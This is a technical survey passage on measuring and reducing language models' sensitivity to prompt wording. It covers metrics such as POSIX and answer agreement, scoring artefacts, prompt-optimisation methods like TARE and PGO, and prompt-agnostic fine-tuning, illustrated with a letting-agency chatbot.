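The first three measures use only the column averages, so they don't reflect which questions the model answered correctly. A made-up test of ten rent questions, each asked in two wordings, illustrates this.

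| Questions | Wording A | Wording B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 5 | right | right |
| 6 and 7 | right | wrong |
| 8 and 9 | wrong | right |
| 10 | wrong (6,000 euros) | wrong (8,400 euros) |

The two wordings give the same answer on only five of the ten questions, but the overall scores don't show this. Both wordings score 70 percent, so the standard deviation and the gap are both 0 and the worst-prompt score is 70 percent. The all-correct score is 50 percent. Questions 6 to 9 each have *p*ᵢ = 0.5 and so a variance of 0.25, which makes the average variance over all ten questions 0.10. Question 10 adds nothing to the variance because both answers are wrong, but it lowers answer agreement because the two wordings give the tenant different totals.

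Romanou and colleagues express the per-example variance as a share of the total variance. The twenty marks in the table have a total variance of 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. Of this, 0.11 comes from some questions being consistently harder than others and the remaining 0.10 from wording, so wording accounts for 48 percent. In their tests of real models, wording's share reached about half. This percentage can mislead when a model gets nearly everything right, because the total variance is then very small and a handful of unstable questions can make up most of it.

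For each question, Zhuo and colleagues average the difference in correctness over every pair of wordings. When answers are marked either right or wrong, this average equals the per-example variance multiplied by 2*m*/(*m* − 1), which gives 0.40 in the invented example. They generally treat values under 0.1 as robust.

The choice of measure depends on what varies. A worst-prompt score makes sense for application prompts, since each wording is a template used for every question. When each tenant's question has its own rewordings, the third version of one question shares no template with the third version of another, so averaging scores across all the third versions means little. The all-correct score and the per-example variance still work in that case.

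Faghih and colleagues also count the questions a model gets right under at least one wording, which would be 90 percent in the invented table. They treat this as a rough upper bound on what the model knows but can't reliably retrieve, though some of the correct answers may be luck. When they had models paraphrase a question before answering, GPT-3.5's share of correct answers rose from 9.2 to 12.3 percent, but wrong answers rose from 39.5 to 68.2 percent because it declined to answer far less often.

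Every report should state the number of wordings, since adding more can only widen the gap between the best and worst wordings and lower the all-correct score. Chance also widens the gap. If a chatbot had an independent 80 percent chance of answering each of 200 questions correctly with any wording, the best and worst of ten wordings would still typically differ by about nine percentage points. Running one wording ten times shows how large a gap arises with no change in wording.

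### Measures that look behind the answers

Right and wrong marks miss some kinds of instability. POSIX, the index from Chatterjee and colleagues, uses the probabilities behind the answers. Take *N* wordings *x*₁ to *x*ₙ of one request, with the model's responses *y*₁ to *y*ₙ, where response *y*ⱼ is *L*ⱼ tokens long. The sensitivity on that request is

ψ = 1/[*N*(*N* − 1)] × Σᵢ Σⱼ (1/*L*ⱼ) × |log [P(*y*ⱼ | *x*ᵢ) / P(*y*ⱼ | *x*ⱼ)]|.

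Each term takes the model's response to one wording and compares the probability of that response under another wording with its probability under the wording that produced it. The logarithm turns the ratio into a difference, the absolute value makes increases and decreases count equally, and dividing by length stops long responses from dominating. POSIX is the average of ψ over all requests in the test. With natural logarithms, the 0.13 for paraphrases reported above means that a change of wording typically multiplies or divides the probability of each token by about 1.14. The 1.05 for templates means a factor of nearly 3.

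The index rises when a model gives a different wrong answer each time, which accuracy can't detect, and when the answer stays the same but the model's confidence in it swings. Chatterjee and colleagues point out that it can also rise when two answers say the same thing in different words. To compute it, a developer needs a model or service that provides the probability of a chosen response under a chosen prompt. In their tests of eight open models, adding a single solved example almost always lowered the index, but neither more parameters nor instruction tuning reliably did. Changing the template had the largest effect on multiple-choice questions, while paraphrasing usually had the largest effect on open-ended ones.

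Neither POSIX nor answer agreement can expose a chatbot that quotes 7,000 euros to everybody. *Measuring Intent Comprehension in LLMs* proposes a measure that can. The researchers took estimation tasks with numerical answers and gave each task 12 sets of facts, so that there were 12 different things to ask. They wrote each request in ten paraphrases and collected 25 responses to every prompt. After scaling the answers *v* to a variance of 1, they split that variance into three parts:

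- intent sensitivity = Var(E[*v* | intent]), the part due to what the user wants
- articulation sensitivity = E[Var(E[*v* | prompt])], taken within each intent, the part due to phrasing
- residual uncertainty = E[Var(*v* | prompt)], the variation among repeated answers to one prompt.

The three shares add up to 1. In a good model, intent explains a large share of the variation and phrasing a small one. Intent explained only about 20 percent in the two smaller Llama models (3 and 8 billion parameters), against about 50 percent in the larger Llama and Gemma models. The smaller models also reacted less to phrasing, so anyone who measured only phrasing would have preferred them, even though their answers hardly responded to the facts either.

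### How much of the sensitivity comes from the scoring

Hua and colleagues argue that much of the published evidence for prompt sensitivity reflects flawed scoring. Many tests ignore the model's written answer and instead compare the probabilities it gives to the options A, B, C and D immediately after the prompt, taking the highest as its choice. Others search the output for an exact string. A model that would write "The correct option is B" can fail both kinds of test even when B is right, and whether it begins its answer that way depends on the prompt template.

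To test this, the researchers ran seven models on six benchmarks and replaced the rigid marking with a judge, Gemini 2.0 Flash, which was given the question, the correct answer and the model's response. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, the standard deviation of Gemma-2's accuracy across the 12 templates fell from 0.28 to 0.005. The rank correlation, which is 1 when every template ranks the models in the same order, rose from 0.30 to 0.92 among the four open models. On the MATH benchmark, the ordinary marking software already recognised equivalent expressions and produced rankings about as stable as the judge's, so a careful parser can work about as well as a judge.

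Subasic and colleagues found that judges are also sensitive to wording. In JudgeSense, rewording the instruction lowered judges' agreement by an average of 5.7 points on whether a statement was true, and by 18.1 points on rating coherence from one to five. When the researchers collapsed those ratings into high and low, the drop shrank to 7.4 points. Hua and colleagues' result still stands, because their judge had the correct answer in front of it, a second judge gave nearly the same scores, and human markers closely agreed with it. But the JudgeSense results suggest that the letting agency's developer should ask a judge for right or wrong rather than a mark out of five, and should keep the judge's instructions fixed throughout.

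The human markers also provided the paper's best evidence that wording still affects results. They marked answers to 50 questions from each benchmark under all 12 templates. On 73 percent of questions, all 12 templates gave the same result, right or wrong. Agreement was 86 percent on ARC-Challenge but only 52 percent on GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions. Hua and colleagues call these rates notably high, and agreement across all 12 templates is a strict standard. But the ARC-Challenge answers came from Gemma-2, the model whose standard deviation had fallen to 0.005. Its average barely changed between templates, even though the outcome on 14 percent of the sampled questions depended on the template. The invented table shows the same pattern.

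Faghih and colleagues found the same thing in freely written answers from 13 models. GPT-4.1 got 38.3 percent of a set of short factual questions right in their original wording, and 38.4 percent when each question was given its most common verdict across wordings (correct, incorrect or not attempted). But the most common verdict differed from the verdict on the original wording for 13.9 percent of questions, and different wordings produced at least two different verdicts for 29.7 percent. The researchers turned off random sampling but did not subtract the variation that appears when the same prompt is repeated, so a little of this difference may come from the service rather than the wording.

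The two sides are therefore mostly measuring different things. The findings of Hua and colleagues can reassure someone who wants to rank models, provided the marking is sound. But a stable average is little comfort to a tenant who asks one question in one wording.

### Vague instructions and broken formats

Some tests also exaggerate sensitivity to wording because their prompts barely tell the model what to do. In *Revisiting Prompt Sensitivity in Large Language Models for Text Classification*, Pecher, Spiegel and colleagues (2026) compared ten minimal prompts, which present the text without instructions, with ten that state the task and list the permitted answers. On multiple-choice exam questions, the base version of Llama 3.1 8B averaged 43.6 percent with the minimal prompts, with a standard deviation of 14.4 points. With instructions, the average rose to 57.0 percent and the standard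 deviation fell to 0.6 points. For judging the sentiment of film reviews, the average rose from 69.2 to 85.4 percent and the standard deviation fell from 7.3 to 4.3 points.

When the researchers scored by label probabilities, however, instructions made results worse for sorting news articles, and for film reviews on two of the three models. Adding two solved examples per category to the instructions removed most of the remaining sensitivity. The researchers also trained simple classifiers on the models' internal states and found that vague prompts had only a marginal effect until the final layers. The models seem to have computed the answer but failed to output it in the expected form.

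A prompt that lists the permitted answers is not strictly an error-free version of one that doesn't, because it contains more information. The finding still helps developers, who can state the task once in the application prompt. It is less reassuring for people who type directly into a model without such a prompt, because they often don't say what they want the model to do.

Rigid marking is the right test when software reads the answer. Suppose the letting agency's booking system needs the total in JSON, a text format with named fields that programs can read. In *Probing Instruction Execution Stability of Large Language Models under Semantic Paraphrase*, Maiti and Chowdhury asked eight open models to sort 4,000 news items into four categories and return the category, a supporting quotation and three key phrases as JSON. They used an original prompt and three rewordings, and ran each three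 times.

For most of the models, rewording the prompt left the categories stable but sometimes broke the output format. Qwen2.5-7B produced readable JSON for 98.6 percent of items under the original prompt and 97.9 percent under one rewording, but only about 31 percent under the other two. Its categories still matched those from the original prompt about 95 percent of the time. Chance can't explain the drop in readable JSON, because three runs of the original prompt agreed for 98.4 percent of items on whether the output was readable. Mistral-7B and Hermes-3 produced readable JSON for at least 96 percent of items under every wording.

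The published prompts suggest that some rewordings failed because they dropped the word "list", a possibility that Maiti and Chowdhury did not investigate. The original prompt and the rewording that worked for Qwen both require the key phrases to be "a list". The two rewordings that failed require only that the field contain three phrases. In the failed output that the researchers print, Qwen wrote three phrases in a row without the brackets that make a list in JSON. Dropping the word perhaps changes the request slightly, and an automatic check of meaning could easily miss that. The missing word can't explain every failure, though, because Llama 3's output also broke down under the rewording that kept it.

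### Measurements on recent models

Romanou and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5 on six multiple-choice benchmarks. The most harmful of three kinds of paraphrase lowered accuracy by an average of 0.4 points for Opus 4.5 and 5.7 for GPT-5. The worst word-level changes, such as typing errors, lowered both models' accuracy more. GPT-5's figure may overstate its sensitivity to wording because the researchers ran it with minimal reasoning and only once per prompt, so the figure includes chance variation. Across all the models and types of change they tested, a single change altered the ranking of models in 63 percent of cases.

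JudgeSense covers some later models and separates the effect of wording from chance variation. The table gives the percentage of items on which a judge returned the same verdict twice.

| Judge | True or false, identical prompt | True or false, reworded | Coherence from 1 to 5, identical prompt | Coherence from 1 to 5, reworded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 99.0 | 96.0 | 91.6 | 73.6 |
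| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 99.2 | 97.6 | 90.2 | 84.0 |
| Kimi K3 | 99.2 | 94.8 | 90.4 | 83.2 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 92.2 | 90.4 | 74.2 | 72.0 |

On the simple question, these models lost 2 to 4 points when the prompt was reworded, far less than the huge swings of 2023. On the rating scale, Opus 4.7 still lost 18 points. Most disagreements in the study's coherence ratings were between neighbouring ratings, such as a 3 that became a 4.

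*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) measures the effect of wording on agents, which carry out tasks with tools, by dividing their accuracy on paraphrased instructions by their accuracy on the originals and capping the result at 1. This ratio is one of several components of the paper's overall reliability score, which improved only slightly over two years of model releases while accuracy rose much more. Because the ratio compares two averages, it has the limitation already described, and the invented table would score 1.

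Developers can't infer a model's robustness to wording from its size or from whether it has a reasoning mode, in which it writes out intermediate steps before answering. They have to measure it on the task at hand. In the Qwen 3 family, Faghih and colleagues found that reasoning improved both accuracy and consistency, and that larger models were more consistent, though many answers still flipped. *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (2026) reports tests of models that score how well a robot has followed an instruction. In those tests, reasoning made GPT-5.1 more robust to paraphrase but Claude Sonnet 4.6 less robust, and larger models within a family tended to be more sensitive. In JudgeSense, size did not predict stability among three Qwen 3 models.

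Developers also have to test the product that people will use. Bellibatlu and colleagues ran Claude Haiku 4.5 on the same items directly and through an agent harness, the software that wraps a model to let it work on tasks in several steps. The harness sent items in batches of fifty and offered no control over randomness. With the harness, agreement on identical coherence prompts fell from 99.8 to 68.4 percent, and agreement across wordings fell from 79.2 to 56.0 percent. These results come from one model in one harness, but they are reason enough for the letting agency's developer to test the finished chatbot, with its price list and usual settings, as well as the underlying model.

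## Optimising an application's prompt over many wordings

A developer who can measure the effect of wording can try to reduce it, and the application prompt is the easiest part of the system to change. Prompt optimisation automates the rewriting. However, the usual search does not account for variation in how requests are worded, so it can return a prompt that scores well on the labelled cases but badly on the same requests when they are reworded.

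### The ordinary search loop

*A Cross-Domain Evaluation of Prompting Techniques for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a typical search. The developer writes a base prompt and divides the labelled cases into a training half and a validation half. A program runs the prompt on the training cases and collects the ones it gets wrong. A language model receives the prompt and these failures and writes several revisions. The program scores each revision on the validation cases, keeps the best and repeats the process, for three rounds in this study. It then scores the final prompt once on a separate test set.

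For the letting agency, the failures might include a stay of six weeks that the chatbot charged as six months, and a revision might add the line "Check whether the stay is in weeks or months." *Simplicity Goes Far* (2026) gives the goal of such a search formally. In simplified notation, it is

best *p* = arg maxₚ E[*s*(*p*, *x*, *y*)],

where *p* is the application prompt, *x* a user input, *y* the right response and *s* a score between 0 and 1. E is the average over the cases the application will meet, and a fixed budget limits how many test runs the search may use. In practice, the developer replaces E with an average over the labelled cases.

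This formula doesn't account for other wordings. Each labelled case appears in one tenant's words, and the program tests each candidate prompt exactly as written. A prompt can therefore win because of an advantage that disappears when the wording changes.

One such thing is luck. If twenty prompts each have a true accuracy of 80 percent and make independent errors, the luckiest will typically score about 87 percent on 100 validation cases. *The Optimizer Is the Agent* (2026) describes a search in which the prompt with the best validation score got 49.3 percent on 150 test questions, while a prompt that had skipped validation got 52.0 percent. The paper's explanation is that the agent running the search had a better sense of what generalises. But the difference is only four correct answers, so chance could also explain it.

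A prompt can also score well for a bad reason. *Textual Gradients are a Flawed Metaphor for Automatic Prompt Optimization* (2025) found that the search had improved the score of one unusually successful prompt, for a set of puzzles about who is lying, by adding incorrect instructions. Occasionally the search makes a prompt worse. In *Grammar-Guided Evolutionary Search for Discrete Prompt Optimisation* (2025), an optimiser called OPRO replaced a task's two permitted labels with "Positive" and "Negative", neither of which was valid.

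Finally, an optimised prompt can work well only on the kind of input used in the search. Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Prompt Optimization for Large Language Models Against Distribution Shifts*, optimised prompts for judging the sentiment of customer reviews. On Yelp reviews, prompts optimised on Yelp averaged 79.7 percent, while those optimised on reviews from the shopping site Flipkart averaged 69.1 percent.

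### Two things to vary, two ways to score

A search can account for wording by varying the application prompt or the user input. Let *A*(*p*) be the accuracy of application prompt *p* on *n* labelled cases, *W*(*p*) a set of error-free rewordings of *p*, and *V*(*x*) a set of error-free rewordings of the user input *x*. For each kind of variation, the search can optimise for the average or the worst case.

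| What varies | Average-case objective | Worst-case objective |
|---|---|---|
| Application prompt | maxₚ of the mean of *A*(*p*′) over *p*′ in *W*(*p*) | maxₚ of the minimum of *A*(*p*′) over *p*′ in *W*(*p*) |
| User input | maxₚ of (1/*n*) Σᵢ [mean of *s*(*p*, *x*′, *y*ᵢ) over *x*′ in *V*(*x*ᵢ)] | maxₚ of (1/*n*) Σᵢ [minimum of *s*(*p*, *x*′, *y*ᵢ) over *x*′ in *V*(*x*ᵢ)] |

When answers are either right or wrong, the worst-case objective for user input is the all-correct score.

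Variation in the user input matters more to tenants than variation in the application prompt, which changes only when someone at the agency edits it. Stability under rewordings of the application prompt still has some value, because people do edit prompts and because a prompt whose close variants all work is less likely to have scored well by luck. But this stability doesn't guarantee that the chatbot will respond well to a tenant's phrasing.

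One prompt can do better than another on average but worse in the worst case, as P does in this invented example. A developer tests prompts P and Q on 100 questions, each worded as a full sentence, as part of a long story and as a short note. P fails on 30 of the short notes and nothing else. Q fails on the same 16 questions in all three wordings.

| Application prompt | Full sentences | Long stories | Short notes | Average case | Worst case |
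|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 100% | 100% | 70% | 90% | 70% |
| Q | 84% | 84% | 84% | 84% | 84% |

An ordinary search on emails written in full sentences would choose P, and so would the average-case objective. The worst-case objective would choose Q.

I don't think either choice is right in general. If tenants use the three styles equally often, P gives more correct answers. But people who write short notes probably do so most of the time, so P would repeatedly fail the same tenants. Q works equally well for all three styles, but no tenant can get a correct answer to 16 of the questions. The best result would be a revision of P that also handles short notes, and we can only search for one if the search's cases include short notes.

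An optimiser can also combine the two objectives. *Stability-Aware Prompt Optimization for Clinical Data Abstraction* (2026) scores each candidate on accuracy together with flip rate, the share of cases whose answer changes when a model paraphrases the application prompt. The model that writes the next candidates receives both the wrong answers and the unstable ones.

### TARE: choosing a prompt by its worst paraphrase

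Wan, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Magic Words*, apply the worst-case objective to the application prompt. They call a prompt "sharp" if slight rewordings cause many more errors, and their method, TARE, searches for prompts without this weakness. Its goal is

minₚ max *L*(*p*′) over *p*′ in *B*(*p*, *ρ*),

where *L* is the loss (here, the error rate) and *B*(*p*, *ρ*) contains every prompt within a distance *ρ* of *p* in meaning. Nobody can list all of those prompts, so a language model samples a few and also judges whether they are close enough. Each round has five steps:

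1. A model writes three paraphrases of the current prompt. Its instructions are to keep the intent, change little and look for versions that might perform worse. In the paper's example, "You are a helpful counting assistant" becomes "You are a supportive counting assistant", and "count" becomes "tally".
2. The program runs the paraphrases on three training questions and picks the one with the highest loss.
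3. A model receives the current prompt, its worst paraphrase, the losses of both and written feedback on the failures. It then proposes a repaired version of the current prompt.
4. The program samples three paraphrases of the current prompt and three of the repaired one. It keeps the prompt whose worst paraphrase does better.
5. The program compares the old and new worst paraphrases on separate validation cases. It accepts the change only if the new one does at least as well, by a margin the developer can set. Otherwise it samples more paraphrases or restricts them to smaller changes.

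The validation step is needed because a paraphrase can easily look bad on three questions by chance.

A variant called ATARE sorts the parts of a prompt into constraints (such as the output format), method (such as "think step by step") and style. It rewrites style freely and constraints only slightly, because changing a constraint tends to break the task. This keeps the paraphrases faithful, but the search then tests only small changes to the constraints, where wording matters most.

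Wan and colleagues tested both methods on three reasoning tasks and a set of school maths problems, using five models to answer the questions and two to run the search. Averaged over all forty combinations, TARE scored about 2.6 percentage points higher than TextGrad, a widely used optimiser that considers only accuracy, and ATARE scored about 3.6 points higher. The gains were uneven. On a task that involves tracking objects as people swap them, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet running the search, Llama 3 8B scored 64.5 percent with TextGrad, 72.3 with TARE and 78.5 with ATARE. The choice of method made no difference to Gemini 1.5 Pro's score on that task (99 percent) or to Llama 3 8B's score on the maths problems (81.8 percent).

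These figures measure test accuracy with the final prompt as written. They are good evidence that searching among paraphrases finds better prompts, at least for models from 2023 and 2024. They are only indirect evidence for the paper's main claim, that the prompts keep their accuracy when reworded. A direct test would paraphrase the finished prompts and compare their worst scores. The paper also varies only the application prompt, so the results don't show whether users can word their questions more freely.

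The extra computation is moderate. With *K* paraphrases in the first step, *M* proposed repairs and *K̃* paraphrases in the fourth step, each round tests *K* + (*M* + 1)*K̃* prompts. The paper's settings give 3 + 2 × 3 = 9 prompts, each tested on three questions, which takes 27 model runs a round and 324 over twelve rounds. Comparing only the current prompt with one revision would take 6 runs a round. The acceptance test is additional and can take more runs than everything else, since a single pass through 100 validation cases takes 100 runs. Wan and colleagues found that accuracy rose as they increased the number of paraphrases from one to three and then levelled off, so there seems to be little reason to use more than three.

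### PGO: optimising against altered inputs

Shi, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Auto-Prompt Generation is Not Robust*, vary the text that an application's prompt has to process, not the wording of the prompt itself. Their nine kinds of alteration fall into two groups, surface noise (typing errors, changed letters, extra characters and meaningless social media handles) and rewordings (synonyms, added or deleted filler words, paraphrases and changed sentence structure). These groups roughly correspond to user errors and error-free variants, although the noise group contains no missing or false facts.

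The method, PGO, runs for five rounds. A model alters some inputs to lower the score while keeping the text close to the original. Another call to the model compares the originals with the altered versions and describes the changes in general terms. The model then rewrites the application prompt to handle such changes and paraphrases the result to produce more candidates. The program adds up each candidate's performance over all the kinds of alteration and keeps the best, so the objective is average-case.

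On six classification datasets with altered inputs, GPT-3.5 averaged 74.3 percent with PGO's prompts and 72.9 percent with hand-written ones (calculated from the individual scores; the paper gives PGO's average as 73.2). On news summaries, PGO scored about 21 to 22 on ROUGE-1, which measures word overlap with a reference summary, compared with about 15 for hand-written prompts and 17 for EvoPrompt, another optimiser. EvoPrompt's classification results are not a fair benchmark, since it scored about 1.5 percent on a dataset of question types, apparently because the prompt it had found for a different model didn't list the categories properly.

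Shi and colleagues also compared scores on clean and altered inputs for GPT-4o-mini. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Dataset | Hand-written prompt, clean | Hand-written prompt, altered | PGO, clean | PGO, altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product reviews | 86.3 | 83.0 | 86.8 | 83.5 |
| Film reviews, five grades | 41.5 | 41.6 | 44.5 | 42.5 |
| Question types | 63.3 | 59.2 | 65.3 | 61.1 |

PGO's prompts scored higher on both kinds of input, but their accuracy fell at least as much as that of the hand-written prompts when the inputs were altered. On these datasets, PGO found better prompts but didn't make the model less sensitive to altered inputs. In a cross-test on summaries, prompts optimised against noise and prompts optimised against rewordings did almost equally well on either kind of alteration, which fits this reading. Including altered inputs in the optimisation still helped,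 since PGO scored lower on every task when the researchers left out the stage that creates them.

Two simpler approaches did less well. In the first, the researchers gave an ordinary optimiser all the altered texts as training data. The resulting prompts did slightly worse than the hand-written ones on classification and clearly worse on summaries. The researchers suspect the mixture was too diverse for the model to work out what to fix, but they didn't test this. In the second, they added a sentence to the hand-written prompt describing the kind of alteration to expect. On question types with surface noise, this scored 52.5 percent, against 65.3 for PGO. A PGO run takes little compute, using from about 26,000 tokens for film reviews to a little over a million for news summaries.

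### An earlier method for shifts between user groups

In 2023, Li and colleagues addressed a related problem, in which a developer has labelled cases from one group of users and wants the prompt to work for a second group whose messages are unlabelled. A letting agency would be in this position if it had labelled emails from long-term tenants and then started letting to students.

The GPO method first has a model write several prompts from different portions of the labelled data. Each prompt then labels the new group's messages, and GPO keeps only those on which enough prompts agree. Finally, an ordinary optimiser searches for one prompt using both groups together.

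With GPT-3.5 and labels from Yelp only, the ordinary optimiser's best prompt scored 78.4 percent on Flipkart reviews, and GPO's scored 80.5 percent. Prompts optimised on real Flipkart labels reached 85.1 percent. On a set of common-sense questions, GPO raised the score from 71.2 to 78.7 percent. Keeping only the agreed labels raised label accuracy on the Flipkart data from 81.9 to 94.2 percent.

The method depends on the model labelling the new group reasonably well without help. On reading-comprehension questions whose answers were phrases rather than numbers, fewer than 4 percent of the generated labels were correct, and GPO scored 27.7, well below the 37.1 of a simple human-written prompt. The models are long out of date, but agreement between prompts still does little to catch wrong labels when all the prompts make the same mistake.

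### Optimising over a diverse set of correct wordings

Another proposal is to search for an application prompt that does well over a large and varied set of wordings, with user errors deliberately left out. No published work seems to put it exactly this way. The closest is *How Important is 'Perfect' English for Machine Translation Prompts?* (Schmidtová, Bafna and colleagues, 2026), which calls for models that are more resilient to both a poor choice of prompt and imperfect English. Like the proposal, it treats these as separate problems, but it doesn't suggest optimising for one without the other.

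A search that tests prompts only on full sentences doesn't penalise a prompt that fails on short notes. Adding short notes lowers that prompt's score and shows the failure to the model that writes the revisions. Li and colleagues offer some evidence that varied inputs help. Prompts they optimised on OpenbookQA, the most lexically varied of three common-sense datasets, scored 79.9 percent on a second dataset, SocialIQA, while prompts optimised on SocialIQA itself scored 75.6 percent. This result is suggestive at best, because the datasets differ in other ways too and the variety was in subject matter as well as phrasing.

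The wordings used to optimise the prompt should come from more than one source and include some that are nearly identical except for a changed fact, as in a test set. They should vary as users' messages do, such as in length, order of facts, formality, and whether the message is a question, a command or a bare list of figures.

The reasons to keep errors out are the same as in testing. Some errors call for a different response, and a mixed score doesn't show which problem has improved. Shi and colleagues got poor results from a mixture of altered texts, which may be another reason, but their mixture contained correct rewordings as well as typing errors, so the results don't show that errors were to blame.

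Schmidtová and colleagues give a reason to begin with correct wordings. They tested four prompts from systems in a translation competition and a minimal prompt that only named the languages. They added realistic errors to the four competition prompts, but not to the text to be translated. Across six models and three language pairs, the choice of prompt affected translation quality more than the vast majority of the errors did.

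The same experiment shows why good results with correct wordings are weak evidence that a prompt will tolerate mistakes. A normally good prompt with many errors could do worse than the minimal prompt. Prompts also differed in how consistently misspelling reduced translation quality. The correlation between quality and closeness to the original wording was 0.71 for one prompt and −0.01 for another, though this measures how steadily quality falls, not how far. A search that never includes a misspelled request cannot detect this difference, so it cannot use it to favour the second prompt.

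The search could even make the chatbot worse at handling messages with missing facts. If every case in the letting agency's set has a total as its right answer, an instruction such as "Always give the total in euros" can only help the score, while an instruction to ask about a missing length of stay can't raise it. The search might then delete the instruction to ask in order to make room for the one about totals. The sensible arrangement is to leave incomplete messages out of the score that drives the search, but to test every finalist prompt on them and reject any that has stopped the chatbot from asking for missing facts.

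### What 132,000 prompt variants suggest about good instructions

Xie, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Prompt Engineering*, looked for features that make an instruction stable. They took 12,000 instructions covering code, maths, creative writing and other tasks, and had Gemini 2.5 Flash write ten variants of each, giving 132,000 prompts including the originals. Qwen-Plus answered them all, and Grok 4 Fast graded the answers from 1 to 100.

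Instructions with higher average scores had lower standard deviations across their eleven versions. The fitted line is

mean score = 93.60 − 1.083 × standard deviation,

and it accounts for 70 percent of the variation in mean scores. Xie and colleagues call this a scaling law, but some of it is arithmetic. If ten versions score 90 and one fails with 20, the mean drops from 90 to about 84 and the standard deviation rises from 0 to about 20. With a fixed maximum score, occasional failures lower the mean and raise the spread at once.

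The variants also mix different problems. In each set of ten, two are paraphrases and two change the style, but the other six add irrelevant background, vague conditions or typing errors. The judge graded all the answers against the original instruction, so an answer that correctly followed a vaguer variant could lose marks.

The researchers then compared the 3,247 instructions that combined high scores with low variation against the rest. These instructions stood out for their domain terms, such as "algorithm" or "protocol", and explicit action directives, such as "compare and contrast" or "step-by-step explanation". This comparison alone can't show that the words cause the stability, because "algorithm" also indicates that the task is about programming.

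To test the idea, they built an agent that rewrites a request to include both features, and applied it to 2,000 samples for each of six tasks. (A later section covers the difficulties of rewriting users' requests at run time.) The judge's scores were as follows.

| Task | Mean before | Mean after | Standard deviation before | Standard deviation after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code writing | 77.2 | 83.2 | 13.0 | 7.7 |
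| Logic puzzles | 73.5 | 80.3 | 14.2 | 9.5 |
| Format conversion | 80.8 | 84.7 | 11.8 | 8.4 |
| Maths | 75.7 | 78.5 | 13.1 | 10.1 |
| Health | 83.5 | 81.5 | 8.7 | 4.3 |
| Creative writing | 78.9 | 72.6 | 9.1 | 4.3 |

Variation fell everywhere, but in health and creative writing the answers also got worse on average. Xie and colleagues consider this trade-off worthwhile in health because predictable answers are safer. The figures don't establish this, since predictable answers can still be mediocre, and the table doesn't show whether dangerous answers became rarer.

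The agent adds domain terms and directives together, so the experiment can't separate their effects. Lucchetti and colleagues' work on beginning programmers suggests that the directives, or at least the information they carry, are responsible, since changing technical vocabulary alone did little in that work. In one of Xie's examples, the agent rewrites a request for a Python function that sorts a list to specify QuickSort. The answers vary less because the request is now narrower, which the user may not have wanted.

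A developer can add such detail more safely because they know what the product is for. For example, they could tell the letting agency's chatbot to multiply the monthly rent by the number of months, show the calculation and give one total.

### When optimisation doesn't help

Searching over prompt wordings helps newer models less. Yang and Li (2026), in *Compile as Hypothesis*, tested four families of optimisers on qwen3.8-flash, a reasoning model, and found no statistically significant gain in accuracy. Their three business tasks had only 20 final test examples each, too few to rule out a modest improvement. But the result was the same on 190 very hard science questions, where one optimiser tried 28 revisions and accepted none.

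Searches that started from a prompt that fixed rules had rewritten to suit the model sometimes lowered scores sharply. On a financial task, three of five such runs ended with scores of about 0.13, while the original prompt scored 0.67. Searches that started from the original prompt never had such a drop.

Yang and Li conclude that prompt optimisation can correct misunderstandings about format and instructions, but cannot supply knowledge the model lacks or make up for an output limit that cuts answers short. They found one large gain, on the financial task with GPT-6, which they report as 0.14, although the two scores they print, 0.70 and 0.89, differ by 0.19. They estimate that about a quarter of the gain came from the optimiser inferring the scoring rules from its failures and adding them to the prompt. Optimising the prompt of a letting agency's chatbot could likewise raise its score from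 the marking program without making it more helpful to tenants.

The kind of edit matters too. Gong and Wen (2026), in *Why Prompt Optimization Works, and Why It Sometimes Doesn't*, analysed 2,095 successive revisions made by one optimiser. On maths problems, accuracy changes were about 10 points worse for revisions that added general admonitions such as "make sure to" than for revisions that didn't. Most of this difference came from one dataset, and the models already got 97 percent of the maths right, so accuracy had more room to fall than to rise. On logic tasks, changes were about 8 points worse for revisions that added instructions to be brief. The study is observational, and optimisers may add such phrases mainly when a prompt is already performing badly.

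An optimised prompt can also score higher while breaking a requirement that the score doesn't measure. Han and Kim (2026), in *Do Prompt Optimizers Break Requirements They Are Not Scored On?*, ran three optimisers on tasks whose prompts included such requirements, for example that citations be valid. On one question-answering task, exact-match accuracy rose by 21 to 34 points while citation validity fell by 11 to 42. The main cause was that the new prompts made the model reason at length before answering, so a 200-token limit cut off many responses before any answer appeared. With a limit of 1,024 tokens, accuracy rose further and almost all the damage disappeared. This is mildly reassuring about the risk that a search will delete the instruction to ask about missing facts, but the developer still has to check.

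Most of these studies measured average scores, so it is unclear whether a search aimed at stability could help where the average has stopped rising. The sensible default is to keep the original prompt unless the optimised one beats it on held-out wordings. The developer should test both on the same day, because Yang and Li found that scores for an unchanged prompt varied by about 0.007 within a day and 0.028 between days, which is more than many of the gains from optimisation.

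## Training a model on many wordings of the same request

Unlike prompt optimisation, fine-tuning can change how the model handles the tenant's message itself. In ordinary fine-tuning, the developer collects prompts *x* with correct responses *y*, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to reduce the cross-entropy loss,

−log P(*y* | *x*),

which is high when the model gives the correct response a low probability. If every training example uses the same template, this loss contains no information about other templates, and the model may learn to depend on the one it saw. The developer can vary the wording of the training data, add a consistency objective to the loss, or do both.

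### Changing the prompt every few steps

The simplest method is prompt-agnostic fine-tuning, or PAFT. In *PAFT*, Wei, Shu and colleagues (2025) had ten language models write prompts for each task, some after seeing human-written examples and some without examples. They trained on 400 of the prompts and held out 50. During training, the program picks a prompt at random, uses it for four consecutive steps and then picks another. By default, it goes through the training data three times.

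With the letting agency's two hundred answered emails and one email per step, this schedule would take 600 steps and draw about 150 prompts. Each email would appear three times, usually with three different prompts but always with the same right answer. A habit that helps with only one prompt would lower the loss for only four steps.

The researchers fine-tuned LLaMA3-8B on common-sense and reading-comprehension questions using LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights. They compared PAFT with fine-tuning on a single prompt, which they chose in four different ways. They tested all models on the 50 held-out prompts, and the table gives averages over five test sets.

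| Prompt used in fine-tuning | Mean accuracy | Standard deviation across prompts |
|---|---|---|
| None (no fine-tuning) | 61.2% | 8.4 points |
| One written by people | 81.9% | 4.8 points |
| The one with the best training accuracy | 80.3% | 3.6 points |
| One from BATprompt, an optimiser that aims for robustness | 81.6% | 3.5 points |
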